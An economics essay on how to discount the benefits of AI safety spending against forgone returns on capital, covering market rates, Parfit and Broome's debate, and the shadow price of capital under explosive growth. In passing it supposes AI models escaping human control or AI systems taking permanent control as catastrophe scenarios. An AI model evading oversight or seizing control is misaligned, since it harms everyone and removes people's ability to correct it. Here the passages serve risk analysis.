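Part of an investor's return may be income that would have existed anyway. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies an economy in which AI will one day do all the work. Wages are still paid after that, but they go to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are richer when the change happens get a larger share. In the main version of the model, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more of the AI labour.

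Before transformative AI arrives, capital both produces goods and secures its owner a bigger share of future AI labour. Suppose, only for illustration, that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year and that its future labour income would then be worth twice as much as all existing capital. A household that adds a dollar to its wealth can expect an extra 10 cents' worth of that income (5% of $2). If the dollar also buys machines that produce 3 cents, the household's return is 13%. The economy as a whole gains only the 3 cents, because the other 10 cents come from households that saved less.

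In Maresca's model, only capital gives a claim to AI labour. Someone who lends money to a neighbour gets no such claim, so she will lend only at a much higher rate of interest. Maresca calculated these rates with two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive:

| Forecast | One-year rate without competition for AI labour | One-year rate with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Ajeya Cotra's estimates | 3.05% | 9.85% |
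| Based on Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% |

Meanwhile the productive return on capital falls. Households save about 80% of output at first, so machines accumulate and each new one adds less. Households consume less for years to compete for a larger share of AI labour, but none gets ahead because all households in the model are alike and save the same amount. A cost-benefit analyst who used the 16% as the opportunity cost of capital would be counting the reward for gaining a larger share as if it were production.

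Nothing like this is visible yet. Ten-year real yields are below 3%, while the model's thirty-year rates are about 12%, and Horwich reports that Americans' saving rate is close to its historic low. Maresca admits that a saving rate of 80% is extreme. The model also keeps the amount of AI labour fixed. If investors can build more chips and run more AI workers, some of their wealth will go into new production. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but the distinction between what an owner gains and what the economy gains holds however large the effect is.

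Competition between companies can have the same result. Suppose a company spends an extra $1 billion to launch a product one month before its rival and earns $400 million from customers whom the rival would otherwise have served. Its return is 40%, but its customers only get the product a month sooner. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 analysis by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in which companies in such a race invest more than is good for them as a group. They see the same pattern in the AI boom, where five firms are building for overlapping markets.

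AI can also help companies charge more for what they already sell. Horwich describes software that works out how much each customer is willing to pay. A shop that uses it may earn a high return on the software without selling any more bread, because its customers pay more for the same goods.

Market power can also make the private return lower than the return to society. When a company with few rivals builds less to keep its prices up, one more data centre could be worth more to society than to the company, because customers would gain from the lower prices.

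### Harms that investors do not bear

An AI company pays for its chips and electricity, but not for the risk that its models escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Horwich mentions the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry about "bad new tasks" such as fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks, which could do considerable harm alongside AI's productivity gains. Software used for fraud may even raise measured returns, since someone sells it and someone else sells protection against it.

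Financial markets barely reflect the harm of a catastrophe that ends humanity. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. If everyone dies, AI shares and government bonds are equally worthless, so extinction risk gives an investor no financial reason to choose bonds over AI shares. She might still avoid the shares because she doesn't want to add to the danger, but she bears only a tiny part of a harm that falls on eight billion people.

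The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how quickly such a harm can offset a high return. A company invests $1 billion in a more capable model and has $1.4 billion a year later, a return of 40%. Society values avoiding a global catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or about $120,000 for each person alive. This estimate is conservative, since rich countries are usually willing to pay millions to prevent a single death.

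| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40% |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | 30% |
| 1 in 2.5 million | $400 million | 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | −60% |

Risks of one in a million per billion dollars add up, because the five companies will spend about $2.5 trillion from 2024 to 2027. If all of that money earned 40%, the gain would be roughly $1 trillion, and an added catastrophe risk of 0.1 percentage points would cancel it. The median answer in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was 10%, which is a hundred times as high.

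Nobody knows how much of that 10% comes from any particular investment. A data centre used to answer customers' questions presumably adds far less danger than one used to train the world's most capable model. Giving up a project also removes little of the risk if a competitor would have trained the same model a month later. The example therefore doesn't establish the true return on AI capital, but it does show that the return depends on a probability that doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

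### Benefits that investors do not collect

A company's return also leaves out some of AI's benefits. A company that discovers a drug with AI collects the price of the drug, but patients may value the extra years of life at many times that price. Other researchers can build on the discovery without paying for it. If the $1 billion in the example also brought $300 million of such benefits, the return to society would fall to zero at an added risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, instead of 1 in 2.5 million. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, the return to society would be 60%, well above what the company earns.

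This reply is correct but incomplete. A private return can understate an investment's value to society as well as overstate it. But the analyst has to compare the benefits, like the risks, with what would happen without the investment. If the drug would have arrived a year later anyway, the investment brings one year of its benefits, which can still be a great deal if the disease kills millions of people a year. An investment that makes chatbots slightly more entertaining has no comparable benefit to set against its risks.

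The two corrections are hard to compare because the evidence about them differs so much. Analysts can estimate what a new drug is worth from trials and from what people pay for small reductions in risk, but they have little beyond expert opinion to estimate how a data centre affects the chance of catastrophe. Leaving out both corrections will not necessarily give an estimate close to the truth, since there is no reason they should cancel.

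### The part that belongs in a cost-benefit test

A test of safety spending should use the return that society gives up, adjusted for risk. Taxes stay in, since society still gets them. Gains that only move money from one owner to another come out. Harms to other people come out as well, and benefits to them go in. The risk premium comes out if the analyst discounts at a safe rate, because otherwise a risky dollar would count as much as a certain one. (The safety project has risks of its own, which need the same treatment.)

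Take the 20% return from the opening example and suppose, again only for illustration, that it divides up like this:

| Step | Percentage points | Remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected private return, before tax | | 20% |
| Gains taken from rivals, workers and customers | −5 | 15% |
| Expected harm to others | −4 | 11% |
| Benefits to others | +2 | 13% |
| Risk premium | −5 | 8% |

After ten years, $1 billion grows to $6.2 billion at 20% but only to $2.2 billion at 8%. If the safe discount rate is 3%, their present values are $4.6 billion and $1.6 billion. Someone who used the headline return of 20% would therefore set the benefits required of a safety project that displaced this investment almost three times too high.

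The result is most sensitive to the expected harm, which is also the entry we know least about. If the expected harm were 12 points instead of 4, the owners would still earn 20% a year, but the return to society would be zero, and the investment would be worth about $740 million to society at a discount rate of 3%.

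## When forgone returns should count against a project

Suppose an investment in AI earns 30% a year after correcting for risk, harm to outsiders and income taken from rivals. This and the other AI figures below are illustrative. At that rate, $1 billion grows to $13.8 billion in ten years. A safety programme that costs $1 billion today and prevents $5 billion of losses from AI-run cyberattacks in ten years earns 17.5% a year, which would be an excellent return in ordinary times. But a government that invested the $1 billion instead could compensate the victims for the full $5 billion and have $8.8 billion left.

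### The argument in four premises

The case against the safety programme depends on these premises:

1. Without the project, someone will invest the money at the market return and reinvest the earnings.
2. The proceeds will go to the people whom the project would have protected.
3. Those people can use the proceeds to replace what they lose, or to buy something they value as much.
4. The project returns less than the investment.

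It follows that the project leaves those people worse off than investing the money and passing on the proceeds would.

Resources' *Discounting the Future* gives a smaller example. An environmental programme costs $100 and brings $150 of benefits in twelve years. Invested at 6% a year, the $100 would grow to $200 over the same period, leaving $50 more for the future. Discounting the $150 at 6% also counts against the programme, because the benefits are then worth only about $75 today, less than the $100 cost. Discounting at the market return is therefore a shorthand for comparing the project with an investment.

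The argument's great strength is that it doesn't require anyone to care less about the future. Weisbach and Sunstein (2008) applied it to climate policy in *Climate Change and Discounting the Future*. In *Discounting Sunstein*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2008) summarises their position as being that even if ethics favours a rate of 1.4%, a government should evaluate climate policy at 5.5% if that is the market return. Though a critic, Quiggin grants that this is broadly correct as a hypothetical statement. Over a century, a billion dollars grows to $4 billion at 1.4% and to $211 billion at 5.5%. Someone who cares about people in a hundred years as much as about people today has good reason to want them to have the $211 billion.

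William Nordhaus made a similar case against Nicholas Stern's low discount rate. He argued that cutting emissions competes with factories, schools and research for the same money, and that a society that wants to help its descendants should start with the investments that earn the most. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, add that refusing to discount will often hurt future generations. They accept that people alive today may owe their descendants more than they are leaving them, but treat that as a separate problem.

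### Would anyone have invested the money?

Governments raise most of their money through taxes, which people pay partly by consuming less. Suppose a tax of $1 billion makes households cut their consumption by $800 million and their saving by $200 million. At a 30% annual return, that $200 million would have grown to $2.8 billion in ten years. Households also lose $800 million of consumption in the first year. These losses are substantial, but much smaller than the $13.8 billion that would have been forgone if the whole tax had come out of saving.

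Britain's Treasury used a rate based mainly on private returns when it introduced discounting in the 1970s, and later switched to one based on social time preference. Part of the reason, according to Freeman, Groom and Spackman's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* (2018), is that the return on capital is the wrong rate for comparing consumption at different dates, or one item of public spending with another. If a government moves a billion dollars from its road budget to AI safety, the public loses a billion dollars' worth of roads, regardless of the return on data centres.

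AI safety spending can displace capital more directly than most public projects do. A company that moves chips from training a new model to safety experiments gives up what those chips would have earned. The effect is less clear when a foundation sells AI shares to pay researchers. The foundation gives up the return, but the data centres keep running under a new owner. Total investment in the economy falls only to the extent that the buyer would otherwise have put the money to another productive use.

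Even money that starts out as investment may not stay invested. The owners reach $13.8 billion only if they reinvest every dollar of return for ten years. If they consume half the return each year, they end up with $4 billion, having consumed about $3 billion.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) makes the simpler objection that investment brings no return in some periods. If the AI boom proved to be a bubble, there would be no forgone returns, but a government that had written a 30% discount rate into its rules would still discount later harms at that rate until someone changed the rules.

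### Would the proceeds reach the people harmed?

Parfit imagines a policy that risks causing genetic deformities in children. If the government intends to compensate each affected child with a large sum, it must set aside almost all of that sum now for a deformity next year, but perhaps only a tenth for one in twenty years, because the money grows in the meantime. This is a reason to worry less about the later deformity, but only if the government will actually pay, which it may not do if, for example, nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. A discount rate makes this condition easy to miss because it reduces the weight given to the later deformity by nine tenths whether or not the child is compensated.

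Victims of AI are often just as hard to identify. Someone whose savings disappear in an automated fraud may never learn which model the thieves used. The fund must also last until the harm occurs, but a government in its third year can spend money that its predecessor set aside for year ten.

Without a fund, the proceeds go to the owners of AI capital. Suppose they consume twenty times as much as the victims of the cyberattack. With an η of 1, an extra dollar is worth a twentieth as much to the owners, so their $13.8 billion is worth as much as $690 million would be to the victims, which is less than the $5 billion the safety programme saves the victims. A 40% tax on the investment's $12.8 billion gain would raise $5.1 billion, just enough to repay the victims, but the government would have to identify them and choose to compensate them.

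The usual formulas leave this problem out. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the field, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that the standard framework treats everyone alive at the same time as consuming the same amount. She calls this simplification far from innocuous. If everyone did consume the same amount, it would hardly matter who received the proceeds.

Defenders of market rates can reply that unfair distribution is no reason to choose a worse investment. Bakija (2015), in *A Primer on Discounting, Climate Change, and Intergenerational Equity*, similarly uses a market rate to identify the economically efficient choice and a social rate to give the ethical value of a future dollar. This distinction is useful when a government can transfer money from the winners to the losers. When it can't, "efficient" means only that the winners could have compensated the losers, who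 remain uncompensated.

### Could money replace what they lost?

In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome explains why some goods need different discount rates from others. Suppose wine costs $5 a bottle and a bank pays 10% interest. With $100 you can buy 20 bottles now. If you bank the money and the price rises to $5.25, you can buy about 21 bottles next year. Giving up wine today therefore gets you about 5% more wine next year, which economists call wine's own interest rate. Timber is similar because trees grow.

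People cannot invest this year's enjoyment of beautiful countryside to get more of it later. In one of Parfit's examples, a new airport would destroy a landscape that people could have enjoyed every year. Broome concludes that the own interest rate of such a scarce resource is about zero, so its later benefits should not be discounted. An analyst who applies the general interest rate to everything therefore misapplies the market method.

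Compensation may also cost more than the growth of the fund suggests. Suppose $5,300 is set aside today to compensate someone for a serious injury in twenty years. At a 30% return, it will grow to $1 million. But if consumption also grows by 30% a year, people will by then be 190 times richer, and with an η of 1, the million will do them only as much good as $5,300 does today. To help the victim as much as a million dollars would now, the fund must pay $190 million, which requires setting aside a full million today. Broome argues against Parfit that if the market is in equilibrium, money in a fund grows just as fast as its usefulness declines. Compensation is cheap only for people who have not become richer, because a million dollars will help them as much as it would now, but they are also the people least likely to own a share of the fund.

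Lifesaving is a harder case. Suppose a hospital could save 100 people this year, or invest its budget and save 130 next year. If a life counts equally in either year, it should wait. But it will face the same choice next year, and if it keeps waiting, it will never save anyone. Broome calls this conclusion ridiculous and suggests how to avoid it. A society that saves more and more people starts with those who have most to gain, such as twenty-year-olds, and saves ninety-year-olds later. At some point, the extra people it could save by waiting would gain so little that waiting is no longer worthwhile. However, no market brings lifesaving to that point, so we can't use an interest rate to find it.

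The plan to invest and compensate fails for the worst AI outcomes. If AI kills everyone in year ten, there is nobody for the fund to pay. If AI systems take permanent control and people survive, the fund's claims on AI companies are worth only what those systems allow. The $13.8 billion is secure only in futures without such a catastrophe, where nobody needs compensation for it. If the money goes to safety work instead, people in those futures still lose the returns, and an analysis must count that loss. Compensation works better for smaller disasters. After an AI-run attack on a power grid, money could repair the grid and repay most of the businesses, though it could not bring back patients who died when hospitals lost power.

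### Forgone returns as an entry in the accounts

Parfit discusses six arguments for a social discount rate and finds the argument from opportunity costs the hardest to assess. He agrees that forgone returns are a real cost. He proposes listing every benefit and cost at the date it occurs, with no discount rate, and including the forgone returns among the costs.

In the cyberattack example, if the $1 billion would otherwise have stayed invested, the project gains $5 billion in year ten but loses $13.8 billion that same year. If the money would have been consumed, the project gains $5 billion in year ten and loses $1 billion today. Discounting at 30% values the benefit at $360 million in both cases. Listing gains and losses by year shows which case applies, but to add up amounts from different years, economists use the shadow price of capital.

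Broome thinks Parfit underestimates how much work the discount rate saves. Without one, an analyst would have to trace every load of timber and concrete through the economy and work out how much well-being people lost at each date because the project used it. Market prices already contain most of that information. For example, this year's timber costs more than next year's because felling the trees now means giving up their growth. Broome considers using prices a hundred times more practical.

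Broome and Parfit disagree less than it seems, since they mostly have different goods in mind. The costs of AI safety are largely chips, electricity and salaries, which have market prices, so Broome's method suits them. The main benefits are fewer deaths and a smaller chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Parfit's warning applies to these benefits because no market sells them.

In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) observes that people who appeal to opportunity costs usually have in mind a project like a dam or a new bus line. A dam sells electricity, so it is natural to compare it with another investment. Preventing harm to people a century from now is much less like a commercial investment.

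### Three claims that can produce the same percentage

Someone who discounts a later benefit at 30% may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own defence.

Pure time preference is the claim that later well-being matters less. Parfit argues against it with the example of nuclear waste, calculating that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives about 300 million, but the conclusion is hardly more acceptable. At 30%, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths 79 years from now. The profits of data centres are not evidence for pure time preference, because they have no bearing on how bad a death is.

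Another claim is that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, which is the growth term in the Ramsey rule. If η is 1 and the victims have become 13.8 times richer, this term correctly reduces the $5 billion of cyberattack losses to $360 million. But it does not make a death matter less, and richer people usually pay more to avoid the same risk of dying.

When later gains are discounted because later people will be richer, Parfit and Cowen object to calling this a discount for time, since some later people may be poor. Cowen would instead give less weight directly to gains for the rich. Broome finds the usual name harmless. Phone companies used to charge less in the evening because fewer people made calls then, and the lower rate was still an evening discount. The name matters little as long as everyone gets richer together.

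The claim that money has other uses is about the cost of a project. It can be true even when nobody is getting richer and nobody is impatient, provided that the project takes money from a productive investment. In a frictionless economy, it leads to the same 30% rate as the claim about richer people, because saving brings the two rates together. An analyst can therefore easily count the forgone returns twice, by entering the lost $13.8 billion as a cost and then discounting the benefits at 30% because the money could have earned 30%.

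### Market returns or ethical judgment

Millner and Heal (2021) write in *Choosing the Future* that the two dominant ways to choose a social discount rate start from market prices and from ethics. Governments have not settled on one. Spackman (2025) counts three main approaches that contradict one another, and he sees no prospect of wide agreement. Two are based on opportunity cost and time preference. The third, favoured by financial economists, is based on the return private investors expect from financing a similar activity. That return is easier to estimate for a toll road than for safety research, whose benefits nobody can charge for.

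*Appropriate Discounting for Benefit-Cost Analysis* recommends discounting at the opportunity cost of capital because this method is general and easy to use, and puts the rate at 6% to 8% after inflation. A report for the New Zealand Treasury (2024) describes a default discount rate of 5%, with 6% for some sectors and 2% as a check. If a government tied its rate to market returns and raised it from 5% to 30% during an AI boom, the present value of the $5 billion benefit would fall from $3.1 billion to less than $0.4 billion.

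In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and Parfit criticized the market rate itself. As Broome reports their argument, interest rates are positive because people save too little, and would fall to zero if people saved as much as they should. Broome replies that more saving makes the economy grow faster. Later people are then richer and an extra dollar is worth less to them, so the right rate stays above zero. Cowen and Parfit's prediction that rates would fall to zero is even less plausible in an economy where machines do all the work, because the return on capital stays high however much people save.

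But Broome doesn't think market rates determine what the living owe to later generations, who cannot buy or sell anything today. He imagines a trust that borrows against the earnings of future people and buys resources for them, which would move a great deal of wealth from the living to their descendants. Interest rates would fall during the transfer, but return to about their earlier level once the economy had stabilized. Since nearly the same interest rate is compatible with two very different divisions of wealth between generations, it cannot show which division is fair.

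Weisbach and Sunstein's argument can still hold despite this objection if a society first decides on ethical grounds how much to leave its descendants, and then uses market returns to decide in what form to leave it. The second step works for harms that money can repair, but a larger portfolio cannot replace descendants' survival or their control over their future.

### Ranking projects under a limited budget

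A finance minister might consider these arguments irrelevant because the budget is limited, and money spent on one project can't go to another that would return more. The New Zealand Treasury accordingly describes the discount rate as the minimum return a government expects from its investments.

The minister is right about projects that pay off at the same time, and needs no discount rate to compare them. If two programmes each cost $1 billion, and in year ten one prevents $5 billion of losses and the other prevents $2 billion, the first is better at any discount rate, as long as the losses fall on similar people.

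When the dates differ, the ranking depends on whether the earlier benefit can be reinvested. Suppose a rival project brings $1.5 billion in year two. If this is cash that the government can reinvest at 30%, it grows to $12.2 billion by year ten, which exceeds the $5 billion. If the benefit is shorter hospital stays, the government has nothing to reinvest. *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future* (Broughel 2018) criticises the opportunity-cost approach for treating all benefits as if they were cash. Ranking by return therefore works well for ports, power stations and state-owned companies, but poorly for projects whose main benefit is saving lives.

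A limited budget also changes which return the government forgoes. The New Zealand Treasury defines opportunity cost as the return on the next best alternative to the public investment. If a ministry funds AI safety and its best alternative was a bridge that earns 6%, it forgoes a 6% return, even while AI shares earn 30%. The higher figure applies only if the government could have bought the shares, or if the spending takes money from people who would have bought them. A foundation with an endowment can keep its shares, so it forgoes the market return when it sells them to fund safety work. It can also invest first and pay for that work later.

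## The shadow price of capital, in ordinary times and under explosive growth

The money for a $1 billion safety project can come from consumption or from investment. If it comes from consumption, people give up a billion dollars' worth of meals, flights and rent this year. If it comes from investment, they lose machines and everything those machines would have produced over the years. The shadow price of capital (SPC) converts this lost investment into lost consumption. It is the amount of consumption today that is worth as much to people as one dollar of capital.

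With this method, an analyst multiplies each dollar of displaced capital by the SPC, leaves each dollar of displaced consumption unchanged, and then discounts all costs and benefits at the consumption discount rate, r_c. The SPC counts forgone returns as a cost, as Parfit wanted, so the discount rate no longer has to account for them.

### How a lost machine becomes lost consumption

The economists Stephen Marglin and David Bradford developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Marglin started with a machine that never wears out and whose owners consume the whole return each year. Losing a dollar invested in it reduces consumption by r_i every year forever. Because this loss is constant and never ends, its present value is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, r_c, so the SPC is r_i / r_c. EPA works through a case with a return of 3.5% before tax and a discount rate of 2%. For each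 dollar of capital lost, owners lose 2 cents a year, which is worth $1 today, and the government loses 1.5 cents a year in tax, which is worth 75 cents, so the SPC is 1.75.

Real machines wear out, and their owners reinvest part of what they earn. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2023) allow for both in *The Shadow Price of Capital*. Besides the two rates, they include μ (mu), the share of capital that wears out each year (d in the earlier formulas), and s, the share of gross returns (returns before subtracting wear) that people reinvest. For the United States, they use r_c = 2%, r_i = 3.1%, μ = 10% and s = 22%.

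With these figures, a dollar of capital produces 13.1 cents in its first year, of which 3.1 cents are the return and 10 cents make up for wear. People reinvest 22% of the 13.1 cents, or 2.9 cents, and consume the other 10.2 cents. Because 10 cents of capital wear out and only 2.9 cents are replaced, 92.9 cents are left. In the second year, that capital provides 9.5 cents of consumption, and so on. If a project displaces the dollar, people lose this whole series of consumption, which has a present value of $1.12 at a 2% discount rate.

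The general formula follows in the same way. Consumption falls by (1 − s)(r_i + μ) in the first year, and each later loss is 1 + k times the one before, where

k = s(r_i + μ) − μ

is the yearly growth rate of the displaced capital. In the example k is −7.1%. Adding up the discounted losses gives the formula of Newell and colleagues:

SPC = (1 − s)(r_i + μ) / (r_c + μ − s(r_i + μ)).

Substituting k makes it much shorter:

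SPC = (r_i − k) / (r_c − k) = 1 + (r_i − r_c) / (r_c − k).

In the last version, the SPC exceeds 1 by the wedge between the two rates divided by r_c − k, the rate at which the loss fades. It fades because people discount later consumption and because most of the displaced capital would have worn out anyway.

### Why the usual value is about 1.1

Newell and colleagues recommend a central value of 1.1 for the shadow price of capital and consider anything from 1.1 to 1.2 reasonable. Their value is low mainly because they exclude the risk premium from the return on capital. American capital has earned about 7% a year before tax, of which roughly 4 points are a risk premium. Taxing the remaining 3% at the historical average of 35% leaves savers with 1.95%, almost the same as the 2% discount rate that Newell and colleagues use.

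If they had kept the 7% rate, the SPC would have been 1.6. That would mean savers lose 5 of every 7 percentage points of return to tax, a rate of 71%, which is about twice what owners of capital actually pay. The same test works for any proposed pair of rates: if the gap between them implies an implausibly high tax rate, some of the gap is probably compensation for risk.

Li and Pizer (2018), in *Discounting for Public Cost-Benefit Analysis*, use rates of 3% and 7% without this correction and prefer an SPC of about 1.5. The two papers share an author and a formula, so the difference comes from the inputs. EPA cites estimates between 1.1 and 2.2.

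The choice between applying an SPC to costs and discounting benefits at a higher rate matters more than the choice of SPC within this range. Newell and colleagues recalculated the government's 2015 analysis of the Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations. With no adjustment for capital, the plan's net benefits in 2030 were $25.6 billion to $45.6 billion. Applying an SPC of 1.1 to every dollar of cost would lower both figures by $0.8 billion, while discounting the benefits at 7% instead of 3% would lower them by about $20 billion.

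### A dollar of capital against $100 in a century

Discounting at the return on capital causes the largest errors when benefits are distant. Newell and colleagues imagine a policy that displaces $1 of capital today and brings $100 of benefits in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is worth $5.20 today. If the displaced dollar would have earned 7 cents a year forever, all of which would have been consumed, the cost at the same 3% rate is $2.33, so the policy easily passes. But an analyst who discounts the $100 at 7% values it at 12 cents, less than the $1 displaced, and rejects the policy.

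The 7% method fails here because it compounds a correction that should apply once. If people would have consumed the return on the lost dollar each year, that return never had a chance to grow for a century. Li and Pizer show that a single discount rate can give the right answer, but that it depends on how many years away the benefit is. For a cost that falls entirely on capital and a benefit that people consume in year T, it is

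(1 + r_c) × SPC^(1/T) − 1.

With the same figures (an r_c of 3% and an SPC of 2.33), this rate is 5.2% for a benefit in forty years and 3.9% for one in a hundred. As T grows, SPC^(1/T) approaches 1, so the rate approaches r_c for any finite SPC.

For a benefit only one year away, the discount rate is 140%, because a single payment has to make up for capital that would have produced returns forever. The right discount rate can therefore exceed the return on capital, which American practice has assumed to be an upper limit.

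Li and Pizer also consider the reverse case, in which the cost falls on consumption and the benefit adds to capital. The right rate is then below r_c. Across both cases, an SPC of 1.5 gives rates from −31% to 55% for a benefit next year, but only from 2.6% to 3.4% for a benefit in a century. For the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide, discounting at 3% and 7% had given estimates of $49 and $5.90, respectively. Using the SPC, they found a range of $34 to $77.

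The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, rejects the shadow-price approach. CEI's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* agree that 7% is the wrong social discount rate, but argue that opportunity cost is an interest rate and that a factor such as 1 or 1.2 cannot represent it. This would be right if owners reinvested all their returns, because the loss would then compound at the full rate of return. But the formula already includes compounding, through k, for whatever share of returns is reinvested. If people reinvest 22% of gross returns, the displaced capital shrinks. The disagreement is therefore about how much people reinvest, and in an AI boom they might reinvest a great deal.

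### American guidance

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s instructions for analysing regulations, described the SPC as "analytically preferred" but told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. In a line that Li and Pizer quote, it added that any agency wanting to try the SPC method "should check with OMB before proceeding". The April 2023 draft dropped the 7% rate and proposed SPC values of 1.0 for an economy that can freely borrow abroad and 1.2 for one that can't. The final version of November 2023 set the default discount rate at 2%.

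Agencies had little time to use the revised Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. Less than a year later, OMB restored the 2003 version, which is now in force.

A government safety programme would come under a different document, Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text, which uses a rate of 7%. An American official following current guidance would therefore compare spending on AI safety with a 7% return, even if the whole cost came out of consumption.

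### Four cases

Explosive growth changes every input to the formula except perhaps the tax rate. Suppose consumption per person grows by 25% a year, pure time preference is 1% and savers pay 35% of their returns in tax. With an η of 1, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 26%, and capital must earn 40% before tax to leave savers with that return. With an η of 2, the discount rate is 51% and the pre-tax return is 78.5%. In the table, μ is 10% throughout, and the three boom cases are illustrations.

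| Case | r_c | r_i | Share reinvested (s) | Growth of displaced capital (k) | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 3.1% | 22% | −7.1% | 1.12 |
| Boom, little reinvestment | 26% | 40% | 22% | 1% | 1.56 |
| Boom, heavy reinvestment | 26% | 40% | 70% | 25% | 15 |
| Boom, heavy reinvestment, η of 2 | 51% | 78.5% | 40% | 25% | 2.1 |

High returns alone raise the shadow price of capital (SPC) surprisingly little. As long as people reinvest only 22% of gross returns, the SPC rises just to 1.56. This is despite a much larger tax wedge: the same 35% tax takes 14 percentage points out of a 40% return, about thirteen times the 1.1 points it takes today.

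The shadow price of capital reaches 15 when people reinvest 70%, because the displaced capital would then have grown by 25% a year, as fast as the economy. Such heavy reinvestment fits an economy in which machines do all the work. Today, much of the saving that replaces worn-out machines comes from income that workers produce. That saving happens whether or not any particular machine exists, so the gap left by a lost machine gradually closes. If machines produce everything, there is no other income to close the gap, and losing a machine also means losing all the machines it would have helped to build.

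Li and Pizer rule out values like 15 for an economy in a steady state. They argue that such an economy should recover from a small loss of capital, which requires k to be zero or less. The SPC then cannot exceed r_i / r_c, Marglin's original value. At the boom rates, that limit would be 1.54. An economy run entirely by machines doesn't recover from such a loss, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

Without a wedge, the SPC is 1 however high returns are. If r_i and r_c are both 26% and k is 25%, the formula gives 1% divided by 1%. The SPC is also 1 when both rates are 2% or 60%, because discounting cancels the return. So a society without capital taxes, market power or other obstacles would have no reason to treat money from investors differently from money from consumers, even during explosive growth.

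With a wedge, the SPC becomes extremely sensitive to the reinvestment rate as k approaches r_c. In the boom with an η of 1, the SPC is 15 if people reinvest 70% of gross returns and 29 if they reinvest 71%. At 72%, k equals r_c and the SPC has no finite value, because the lost consumption grows as fast as it is discounted and its discounted total rises without limit.

That is a sign that the assumptions are wrong. If k is above r_c, waiting another year always makes the eventual consumption more valuable, so people should postpone it for ever. Broome's hospital was in the same position, because it could always save more patients by waiting another year. In an economy that grows by 25% a year, k can easily exceed r_c if η is 0.5, because the discount rate is then only 13.5%.

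Pure time preference also matters far more than it does today. When η is 1 and displaced capital grows as fast as consumption, r_c − k equals ρ, and the SPC becomes 1 + (r_i − r_c) / ρ. At the 40% and 26% rates, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% gives an SPC of about 10, whereas Stern's 0.1% gives 141. Someone who cares a great deal about the future gives more weight to the later benefits of safety work, but must also give more weight to the machines it displaces, which would have served the same future people. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people save less, growth falls from 25% to 24%, and the SPC drops from 15 to 8.

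### When the boom ends

These calculations assume that the boom never ends. At 25% a year, an economy grows more than 4 billion times larger in a century, so at some point the rates must fall. Li and Pizer's appendix contains a version of the formula that works one year at a time:

SPC this year = [(r_i − k) + (1 + k) × SPC next year] / (1 + r_c).

A dollar of capital provides some consumption during the year and leaves some capital at the end, which is valued at next year's SPC. To use the formula, an analyst starts with the first year after the boom, when the SPC is back at its ordinary 1.12, and works backwards to the present.

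This calculation greatly reduces the extreme values. If the boom with heavy reinvestment lasts ten years, the SPC at its start is 2.2 rather than 15, and if it lasts twenty years, the SPC is 3.2. The boom would have to last about 77 years for the SPC to reach even 7.5, and by then the economy would be 29 million times as large.

Disagreements about η and ρ also matter less. For a ten-year boom, the SPC is 1.9 with an η of 2 and 2.2 with an η of 1. Stern's ρ also gives 2.2. With reinvestment of only 22%, the SPC is 1.5, and with 80%, which gave no finite SPC before, it is 2.4. Even if owners reinvested everything for ten years, so that the displaced capital grew by the full 40% a year, the SPC would be 3.2. Someone who expects a decade of explosive growth can therefore use a value of about 2 without settling the ethics of discounting.

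An SPC of 2.2 also implies that safety spending can earn less than capital and still be worthwhile, though the required return is very high. Suppose capital earns 40% a year during the ten-year boom and people discount at 26%. A project whose benefits people consume in year ten must return 26% a year if its cost falls on consumption, and 36% if the cost falls entirely on capital. These required returns are high mostly because of the discount rate. Discounting at 26% divides a benefit in year ten by 10, while an SPC of 2.2 only slightly more than doubles the cost.

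That makes it important again who gains. For people whose consumption hasn't grown, discounting at a ρ of 1% divides a benefit in year ten by only 1.1. The standard formula applies the same r_c to everyone, so it doesn't work for a boom that leaves some people out. An analyst would have to discount benefits to the two groups separately and determine which group would have received the returns on the displaced capital.

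### Taking out risk and harm

The second requirement, that both rates in the formula be free of risk, is hard to meet because AI returns are far from risk-free. Wachter and Wachter assumed that investors require 15% on AI capital, a quarter of which wears out each year, while safe bonds pay about 3%. With those numbers and an s of 22%, the formula gives an SPC of 1.6. The implied tax rate would be 80%, which fails the test that Newell and colleagues applied to the 7% return.

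If taxes are 35% and the rest of the gap compensates investors for risk, the risk-free return before tax is 4.6%, and the shadow price of capital (SPC) is less than 1.1. Some of the gap may instead come from market power, which does belong in the calculation, so the true SPC could lie in between. But a high return in a company's accounts is poor evidence of a high SPC.

Harm to third parties lowers the SPC further, because r_i should be the return to society. If an investment's dangers push its social return below r_c, the SPC falls below 1, and society loses less from displacing a dollar of that investment than from displacing a dollar of consumption. A funder who believes this about frontier AI training would prefer to pay for safety out of the training budget, even though that option would cost the company's owners the most.

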